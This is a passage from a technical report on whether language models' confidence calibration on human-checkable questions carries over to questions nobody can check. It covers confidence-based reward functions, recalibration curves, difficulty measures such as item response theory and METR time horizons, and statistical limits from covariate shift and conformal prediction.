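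Training that also adjusts the model's weights might do better than these probes, which are single linear layers on fixed activations. Kapoor and colleagues found that such training carried calibration over from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, while a probe on an unchanged model did not.

### Putting confidence in the reward

Reinforcement learning changes the whole model by having it attempt many problems and making successful attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound solution, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was.

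Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of -0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence gets -0.01. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

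$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so calibration maximizes the reward for any given answer. The reward is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model can't gain by deliberately choosing an answer that is probably wrong and giving it low confidence.

Some other scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a perfectly calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns -0.19 on average. A wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

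The proof covers only the questions used to compute the reward. To test whether calibration carries over to other questions, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA. They gave it paragraphs to answer from, but removed some or all of the relevant ones for two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

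With the usual reward, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. A model with 63% accuracy would get the same ECE, and the same AUROC of 0.50, by stating 100% confidence every time. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

With the Brier score in the reward, ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other sets. AUROC on the other sets rose from 0.54 before training to 0.68, so discrimination improved as well. The new reward didn't reduce accuracy on the other sets, which was 56%, compared with 54% under the usual reward.

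The ECE of 0.21 is half what it was before training, but seven times the ECE on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training domain is often still high. When they sampled several answers to a question from outside that domain, the model could give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The 0.21 is also an average over six datasets of very different difficulty, so it doesn't isolate transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

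Reinforcement learning also affects token probabilities. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers. They trained Qwen3 models on 500 examples at a time and used the probability of the final answer token as the confidence. In one test, the models learned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe and were then tested on a different set of prompts. For the largest model, ECE on the new prompts was 0.155 before training, 0.135 after reinforcement learning and 0.068 after supervised fine-tuning.

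The usual loss function in supervised fine-tuning is a scoring rule, since it penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer. Models trained this way also answered without reasoning first. Yaldiz and colleagues found that after a model writes out its reasoning, the final token only repeats the conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound. Reinforcement learning with the usual reward can't fix this, because the model almost never produces a better calibrated response that the reward could reinforce. But it raised accuracy by an average of about 3 points more than supervised fine-tuning did, so developers have a reason to keep using it.

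### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has an answer, and the right figure may differ between the two. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both. The reward compares the first figure with the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second with whether the answer from that attempt is correct.

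They trained on maths problems with numerical answers and tested on further problems of the same kind and on three other sets. These are the results for their model with 7 billion parameters, using the confidence stated after the answer. The third row is their version of Damani and colleagues' method:

| Training | Maths: ECE / AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | GPQA: ECE / AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC |
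|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.720 / 0.592 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.789 / 0.627 |
| Brier score added | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.546 / 0.655 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.296 / 0.669 |

The model correctly answered about 78% of the maths problems, 64% of TriviaQA, 38% of GPQA and 5% of SimpleQA, the set of short and often obscure factual questions. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on all three unfamiliar sets, and the other two rewards made it much better.

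CALIBER's confidence also adjusts to difficulty more than Phi-4's dropout probe seemed to. Its average confidence on SimpleQA was about 35%, compared with about 84% after training with the right-or-wrong reward. The model gets only 5% of the questions right, so CALIBER's confidence is still about 30 points too high.

On GPQA, the improvement was almost entirely in the level of confidence. ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 before training to 0.585 after. The Brier score after training was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 that always giving 38% confidence would get. For a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, ECE fell from 0.248 to 0.025 and AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731, so poor discrimination on hard questions isn't inevitable.

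Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the first confidence figure had to predict whether the individual answer was correct and the second the overall success rate. On the maths problems, this made little difference to the smaller model. On the three unfamiliar sets, both models had a higher ECE with the targets swapped, and the larger model's ECE on GPQA was 0.143 instead of 0.025. They suggest that estimating the chance of success from the question alone may teach the model to recognise signs of difficulty, but they haven't tested this directly.

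The researchers also used only training problems that another model with 8 billion parameters solved at most 70% of the time, so the reward was applied to many wrong answers. The results therefore don't show that CALIBER would work in Hager and colleagues' setting, where the model gets nearly every training question right.

### Moving a recalibration curve to harder questions

Recalibration takes much less compute than retraining. Researchers collect some graded answers, plot accuracy against the model's raw confidence, and fit a curve that converts raw confidence into expected accuracy. If answers with 95% raw confidence are correct 80% of the time, the curve turns 95% into 80%.

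Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested whether such curves carry over between GSM8K, the set of simple arithmetic word problems, and GSMHard, which puts larger numbers into the same kind of problem. Their raw confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The table gives ECE on GSMHard when they fitted a flexible rising curve, a method called isotonic regression:

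| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K / GSMHard (%) | No curve | Curve from GSM8K | Curve from GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4 / 35.0 | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.8 / 70.1 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |

The curve fitted to the easier problems reduced the error but left most of it in place. Llama's raw confidence averaged about 99% on the easy problems and 97% on the hard ones. The curve's only input is this confidence, so it can't distinguish the two sets. Near-certain answers to the easy problems were right roughly 80% of the time, so the curve converts near-certainty to about 80%. It applies the same conversion to the hard problems, where near-certain answers were right 35% of the time.

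Applying a calibration curve from hard questions to easy ones usually made calibration worse. With a curve from GSMHard, Llama's ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.166 to 0.355, and Qwen's rose from 0.062 to 0.304. A simpler one-parameter curve also worsened Llama's calibration but slightly improved Qwen's.

Curves sometimes transferred better between models than between levels of difficulty. Qwen's curve from the hard problems reduced Llama's ECE on those problems to 0.095, compared with 0.413 using Llama's own curve from the easy problems. But Qwen's curve from the easy problems raised Llama's ECE on the easy problems from 0.166 to 0.624. Ma and colleagues conclude that the graded answers should come from the same model and from questions of the same difficulty whenever possible.

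Fitting a good curve doesn't take many graded answers. On every dataset tested, 50 gave a substantial improvement, and hard problems required fewer than easy ones because the model made confident mistakes on them more often. For questions that people can check with some effort, grading a few dozen hard answers may therefore help more than grading thousands of easy ones.

### Hard questions with answer keys

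Every hard test set in these experiments has an answer key. Experts wrote the answers to GPQA, and a short calculation gives the answers in GSMHard. Although these questions are hard for the models, the experiments measure transfer from one set of questions that people can check to another.

Researchers also used answer keys to decide which methods to pursue. Hager and colleagues set the amount of dropout without using answers to hard questions, but they chose their unlearning technique by comparing several candidates on a mix of easy questions and 200 GPQA questions. Without graded answers to hard questions, someone could still apply dropout to a new model, but couldn't tell whether its calibration would improve as much as Llama's or as little as Gemma's.

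## Is difficulty a single scale that continues past what people can check?

Difficulty is not a single scale. Models fail some questions that people find easy and solve others that few people can, and a question that is very hard to solve may be easy to check. The most precise measures of difficulty also need answers that somebody can mark right or wrong, so they stop working at or before the point where people can no longer check the answers.

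A single scale would make extrapolation much simpler. On LifeEval, where the margin of error sets the difficulty, researchers can plot a model's overconfidence against difficulty and fit a line. If all questions fell on one such scale, researchers could measure overconfidence on the questions people can check and extend the line to the questions they can't.

### Ways to measure difficulty

School grade is the simplest measure of difficulty, but it ends with university and doesn't always predict which questions models get wrong. Xu and colleagues found GPT-4o about as accurate on college biology as on high school biology.

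Experts can instead rate each question, for example from 1 for easy to 3 for hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared school grade and expert rating with five other measures, including the length of the question and the number of reasoning steps. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, so all seven capture some real aspect of difficulty. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another.

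Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, rated human difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people likely to fail a task. They surveyed people and matched the results to simple features of each task, such as the number of carries in a sum. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97.

Another measure of difficulty is the time a skilled person needs to finish a task. It has a natural unit, and in principle it can keep increasing past the top of school grades and rating scales.

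Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, ignores human opinion and infers difficulty from who gets a question wrong. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied its simplest version, the Rasch model, with language models in place of students. The probability that model $j$ correctly answers question $i$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

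where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. These are the probabilities for three models and two questions:

| | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Difficulty 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers. If 100 models with an ability of 1 try a new question and 27 get it right, the difficulty that fits best is $1 - \ln(27/73)$, or about 2.

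If all 100 models fail, the calculation has no finite answer, because a difficulty of 10 fits the failures almost perfectly but a higher difficulty always fits slightly better. In *ASK-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that determining a question's difficulty requires one model that can solve it and another that can't. In August 2026 they gave two examples of tasks that every model would fail: proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and guessing a number between one and a million. Greater ability can help with the proof but not with the guess, and this difference can't be seen from the failures alone.

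Item response theory also requires someone to mark the answers, so it can't place a question that is past the verification limit.

The Rasch model assumes a single scale, so every model must be more likely to answer an easier question correctly than a harder one. This assumption seems to work reasonably well within one set of questions. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulties for six sets, using results from more than 4,000 models for each, and divided each set into ten groups from easiest to hardest. Newer Qwen3 models, whose answers they hadn't used, also became less accurate with each harder group. But the researchers fitted each set separately, so a difficulty of 2 in mathematics can't be compared with a difficulty of 2 in general science.

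### Hard for people or hard for models

Kordi and colleagues found little agreement between these difficulty scores and the human measures. The two highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. Neither measure was dependable across datasets, since the number of steps correlated at -0.08 on MATH and answer length at -0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

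Human difficulty seemed to predict the accuracy of earlier models better. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest of them from 2023, on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. Accuracy fell clearly as human difficulty rose for almost every task and family. The tasks may partly explain why Kordi and colleagues' result differs, since sums with one to 100 digits vary mainly in length, whereas exam questions vary in many ways.

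Even so, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty, however low, at which people could rely on the answers. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was easy science questions, which it answered almost perfectly.

Much stronger models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can handle. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

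The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and variants of the same task, their average fell to 85.8%. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of getting four independent attempts right. The models can do the tasks, since each of the five succeeded at least once in every family when allowed several attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

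The exam can't show how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a failure would seem absurd to a person. This is the same selection effect as in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but with easy questions. The exam does show that these failures occurred in the same period that AI made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an old question about the equations of fluid flow.

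People and models don't rank questions by difficulty in the same order. Questions at one level of human difficulty may be trivial or nearly impossible for a model, so its calibration at that level is an average over a mix that can change from one subject to the next.

### Does skill carry over from easy questions to hard ones?

If easy and hard questions require the same skills, training a model on easy ones should help with hard ones. Two studies tested this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

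Hase and colleagues gave models either easy or hard questions with answers, then tested them on hard questions. They calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or no data. For example, if a model gets 40% right with no training, 50% after training on hard examples and 48% after training on easy ones, then training on easy examples recovers 80% of the gap.

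For Llama 2 70B, easy data usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard data gave. A handful of easy questions in the prompt was often enough. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. They also found that easy data can be the better choice when hard data contains more mistakes. On one set of science questions, easy data worked better once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

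Kordi and colleagues trained models on one of their ten difficulty groups at a time and tested them on the other nine. Improvements were mostly limited to groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance dropped quickly in the harder half. When the gap was large, training sometimes made models less accurate. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was just as limited.

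The designs differ in several ways:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Six human measures and one based on models | Item response theory |
| Levels of difficulty | Two or three | Ten |
| Training | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 training questions | All of the model's weights, with five passes through one group |
| Main comparison | The same model given hard data | The same model without training |
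| Largest model | 72 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |

Kordi and colleagues argue that human measures don't separate questions by how hard they are for models, so Hase and colleagues' easy and hard sets overlapped, and transfer from easy to hard questions looked stronger than it was. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a model-based measure. However, they used only broad categories of easy and hard, and dividing questions into ten narrow groups allows much larger gaps in difficulty.

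How well transfer appears to work also depends on the comparison. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no improvement from training on any group. This could mean that skill didn't carry over, or that the models had little left to learn. Hase and colleagues' measure avoids this ambiguity by comparing the improvement with that from training on hard data. However, it can make transfer look better than it is in absolute terms, since a model can match the full improvement from hard data and still get most of the hard questions wrong.

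Both studies found that transfer weakens over large gaps in difficulty. Hase and colleagues tested models on college science questions, and the share recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. Skill therefore probably carries over a modest gap better than a large one, but the size of the gap is unknown for questions nobody can check. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of effort produces reliable labels.

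The two studies also measured only accuracy, not calibration. The experiments on trained confidence showed that a model's calibration can fail to carry over to harder questions even when the model can still answer many of them.

### Running out of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human time to measure difficulty. Its time horizons show both the appeal of a single scale and what happens near the top of one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group times skilled professionals on software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

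$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds and $t$ is the time a person needs. This is essentially the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half. If $a$ is 6, $b$ is 1 and $t$ is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the chance of success on a task twice as long is 27%.

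The time people need for a particular task is only a rough guide to whether a model will succeed at it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Within this range, confidence based only on a task's length would therefore do little to distinguish the tasks it completes from those it fails.

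Equal steps in time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily with time outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so the shape of a trend depends partly on the measure.

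The time a software task takes people predicts AI success well overall. Human time was a much worse predictor when METR tried it on video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

In 2026 the best models approached the top of METR's scale. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guesses. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

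The human times become less certain as fewer people can do the tasks, which is also what makes the tasks useful. METR averages only the successful attempts, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it had too few usable ones and relied on an expert's figure instead. A research note from METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests a possible error in the other direction.

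The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were handled. A stable doubling time helps with forecasting progress, but it doesn't help place a particular question on the scale, which extrapolating calibration would require.

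In November METR responded by adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume in advance that human time relates to AI difficulty in the same way on longer tasks, so each extension needs its own measurements. The scale can't be extended this way to tasks that no person can do, because there is no human time to measure.

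### Hard to solve or hard to check

All of these scales measure how hard it is to produce an answer. How hard it is to check one is a separate matter, as some examples show:

| | Easy to check | Hard or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Little work to answer | How many mugs are in this photo? | Will people in 2150 be glad that we built this railway? |
| A lot of work to answer | Find a proof that a computer can verify | How would Europe have developed without the printing press? |

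A proof may take years to find, but a proof-checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. AI systems have produced such proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and people can trust the results even if they couldn't have found the proofs themselves. By contrast, anyone can give a quick opinion about the railway, and a model can say how confident it is in its own, but nobody alive today can find out whether that opinion is right.

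Without tools, people tend to find hard questions harder to check. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge models' answers, participants often overlooked errors on difficult questions. The limit of what people can check depends on the subject and the tools available, so it isn't at a fixed level of difficulty.

The distinction also affects how accurate models are. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answers, so models get much of their training on questions that are easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

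METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

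If this pattern is general, a model will be less accurate on a hard-to-check question than on a checkable one that would take a person just as long. A trend fitted to checkable questions would then overestimate the model's accuracy on hard-to-check ones. It would also underestimate the model's overconfidence on them, unless the model's confidence fell too. The evidence is still thin, and it comes from tasks on which METR's staff could tell good work from bad.

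## When does calibration on checked questions justify trust on unchecked ones?

Calibration on checked questions justifies trust on unchecked ones if, at each level of confidence, the model is right equally often on both. Checked answers alone can't show this, however many there are. If the unchecked questions are like some of the checked ones, statistical methods can correct for differences in how common each kind of question is. If the unchecked questions are unlike any of the checked ones, any conclusion depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the checked answers.

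Let $C$ be 1 if somebody has checked an answer and 0 if nobody has. As before, $h$ is the model's confidence, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A tester can show that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h = p,\, C = 1] = p,$$

but someone who relies on unchecked answers needs

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h = p,\, C = 0] = p.$$

Calibration on checked questions justifies trust on unchecked ones if, among answers given with the same confidence, the checked and unchecked ones are equally likely to be correct.

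Calibration on checked questions justifies trust on unchecked ones when the checked questions are chosen at random. This is easy to arrange when answers go unchecked only because checking costs money. Suppose a model gave 10,000 answers with 90% confidence, and a company grades a random 500 of them and finds that 90% are correct. The accuracy of the other 9,500 is then very likely within about 3 points of 90%.

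Nobody can draw such a sample from questions too hard for people to check, because nobody could grade the answers. There is also reason to expect calibration to differ on these questions, since hard questions tend to be harder for people to check and models tend to be overconfident on them.

### How far unchecked answers can move the total

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to a large set of answers. People can't check 30% of them, and 90% of the rest are correct. If $a$ is the unknown accuracy of the unchecked answers, overall accuracy is

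$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3a.$$

Overall accuracy is 63% if all the unchecked answers are wrong and 93% if they are all right. The checked answers are compatible with every value in between.

The width of the range always equals the unchecked share. These are the ranges when 90% of the checked answers are correct:

| Unchecked share (%) | Lowest overall accuracy (%) | Highest overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
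| 10 | 81 | 91 |
| 30 | 63 | 93 |
| 60 | 36 | 96 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |

Grading more of the checkable answers measures their accuracy more precisely, but only an assumption about $a$ narrows the range. If the model is no more accurate on the unchecked answers than on the checked ones, the upper bound falls from 93% to 90%. If it gets at least 70% of the unchecked answers right, the lower bound rises from 63% to 84%.

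The calculation also works backwards. If someone needs 85% of all the answers to be correct, about 73% of the unchecked ones must be correct. That is a weaker claim than full calibration and may be easier to defend. But this doesn't help someone who uses the model only for questions nobody can check, because the accuracy that matters to them is $a$ itself, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

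### Reweighting the checked questions

The most common assumption is covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given kind of question stays the same. Researchers can then estimate accuracy on the new mix by giving more weight to the graded answers that are more common there. In the form that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use for error rates, written here for accuracy, the estimate is

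$$\text{accuracy on the target} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\, Y\right].$$

The source is the set of graded questions, and the target is the set we want to draw conclusions about. The density ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is the frequency of questions of kind $x$ in the target divided by their frequency in the source.

In the example from the start of the report, a model got 76 of 80 easy questions and 7 of 20 hard ones right. If users bring 20% easy questions and 80% hard ones, each easy answer gets a weight of 0.25 and each hard answer a weight of 4. The estimate is 0.25 × 76 + 4 × 7 = 47 right answers in 100, which is correct. Applying the same weights at each level of confidence gives the model's calibration on the new mix.

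If people can't check any of the hard questions, $p_s(x)$ is zero for those questions, and there are no graded answers to upweight. Reweighting under covariate shift therefore requires a second condition, overlap, which means that every kind of question in the target also occurs in the source.

Reweighting becomes unreliable well before overlap disappears. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted answers a weighted sample is worth:

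$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 graded questions are proofs, but half of the target questions are. Each proof gets a weight of 50 and every other question a weight of about 0.5. The 1,000 graded answers then have an effective sample size of about 40, and the estimate depends heavily on the 10 proofs.

Whether overlap holds depends on how much detail $x$ includes. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, describe a tradeoff in studies that compare treated and untreated people. Recording more about each person makes it more plausible that the two groups differ in no other way that matters, but also makes it harder to find similar people in both groups.

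The same conflict arises with checked and unchecked answers. If $x$ is the full text of a question and its answer, the chance of being correct is the same whether or not anybody can check it, but no unchecked question has a match among the checked ones. If $x$ is only the model's confidence, matches are easy to find, since both groups contain answers with 90% confidence. But we would then have to assume that answers with the same confidence are equally accurate in both groups, which is what we are trying to establish. A useful description needs enough detail to capture what makes the model wrong, but not so much that unchecked questions have no matches.

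Researchers can test for overlap between checked and unchecked questions without knowing which answers are correct. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every case has a probability of at least $\eta$ of being in each group, no classifier can tell the groups apart with an accuracy above $1-\eta$. So if a classifier tells them apart almost perfectly, overlap is poor. For example, if it sorts equal numbers of checked and unchecked questions with 99% accuracy, then at least 98% of the unchecked questions are of kinds that make up no more than 2% of the checked ones. A classifier could probably tell trivia questions from fifty-year policy forecasts easily. It might rely on differences in wording that don't affect the language model's accuracy, but showing this would require graded answers from both groups.

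### The same data can fit different accuracies

Garg and colleagues prove a general limit on what researchers can learn from unlabelled data. Suppose researchers know everything about the source, including how often each answer is correct, and also know exactly which inputs occur in the target. Without further assumptions, they can identify a classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if this knowledge determines a single value of $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each true label given the input (Proposition 1).

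For the proof, suppose two different versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$, A and B, fit everything the researchers know. Take a yes-or-no classifier that gives the answer less likely under A than under B wherever the two differ. Its accuracy is lower if A is true than if B is true, but the data are the same in both cases. More data of the same kind can't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs.

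Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of distribution shift. For example, suppose that half the patients at a clinic have an illness. Of these, 90% have a cough, compared with 50% of the others, so 70% of all patients cough. A program diagnoses the illness in everyone who coughs and is right for 70% of patients. At a second clinic, 60% of patients cough, and nobody knows who is ill.

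| Assumption about the second clinic | Share who are ill (%) | Program's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A cough indicates the illness as often as before | 45 | 72 |
| The illness causes a cough as often as before | 25 | 60 |

The assumption in the top row is covariate shift. The assumption in the bottom row is label shift, in which the share of each true label changes but the inputs that go with each label don't. Both fit the second clinic's records perfectly, but one implies that the program has become slightly more accurate and the other implies that it has become much less accurate.

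The result doesn't rule out useful estimates. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, in which they set a confidence threshold so that the share of graded answers above it matches the model's accuracy on those answers. If a model gets 70% of the graded questions right, 70% of its answers to them will be above the threshold. If only 50% of its answers to new questions are above it, they estimate its accuracy on those questions at 50%.

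They tested the method mainly on image classifiers. On four sets of images, the estimates were off by an average of 4 to 10 points when the new images showed familiar kinds of object in a different style or quality. The average error was 7 to 18 points when the images showed kinds of object that were not in the training data, as if a model had learned the category "dog" from some breeds and then faced others. The method still did better than the alternatives, but it was least accurate on the cases most like questions that people can't check. It would also fail for a language model that makes consistent errors, because confidence would stay above the threshold while accuracy fell.

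### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's predictions and guarantees how often the margin will contain the truth. If the model predicts a number, researchers can get 90% coverage by measuring its errors on 99 labelled cases, sorting them by size, and using the 90th smallest as the margin. For questions with a list of possible answers, the method produces a set of answers instead of a range.

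The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If they are, the range $\hat C$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in \hat C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 10%. In this setting $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the true value. The reason is that the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will have very wide ranges.

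A question people can't check isn't exchangeable with the labelled ones, because it could never have been among them. Tibshirani and colleagues relax the exchangeability requirement by weighting the labelled cases. Their method still guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under covariate shift if researchers know the density ratio up to a constant factor and the labelled data overlap with the new data.

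The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary ranges, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, did so 90.2% of the time. When the researchers changed the mix of test cases, that rate fell to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. They knew the correct weights because they had created the shift.

When few labelled cases resemble the new one, the weighted method produces very wide ranges. The new case also gets a weight, and the range is infinite if that weight exceeds 10% of the total. For example, if all the new questions are of one kind, the method needs at least nine labelled questions of that kind to give a finite range. A very wide range is a useful warning that there are too few similar cases, but the warning is reliable only if the weights are known.

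Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show how much coverage the method can lose when the data aren't exchangeable in some unknown way. If researchers fix a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each labelled case in advance, then

$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

$Z$ is the sequence of labelled cases followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. The distance $d_{TV}$ between their distributions is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if it is always detectable. With 99 labelled cases, equal weights of 1 and distances of 0.04, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 86% instead of 90%. With distances of 1, the lower bound drops by 99 points to below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

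The bound makes no assumptions about how the cases are related, but it is useful only if the distances are small. The distances depend on the true values as well as the inputs, so nobody can measure them for questions without labels.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. If 10% of questions are hard, a method with 90% coverage could be wrong on all of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that guaranteeing coverage for each kind of input, without assumptions about the data, would generally require ranges of infinite average length.

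### What multicalibration adds

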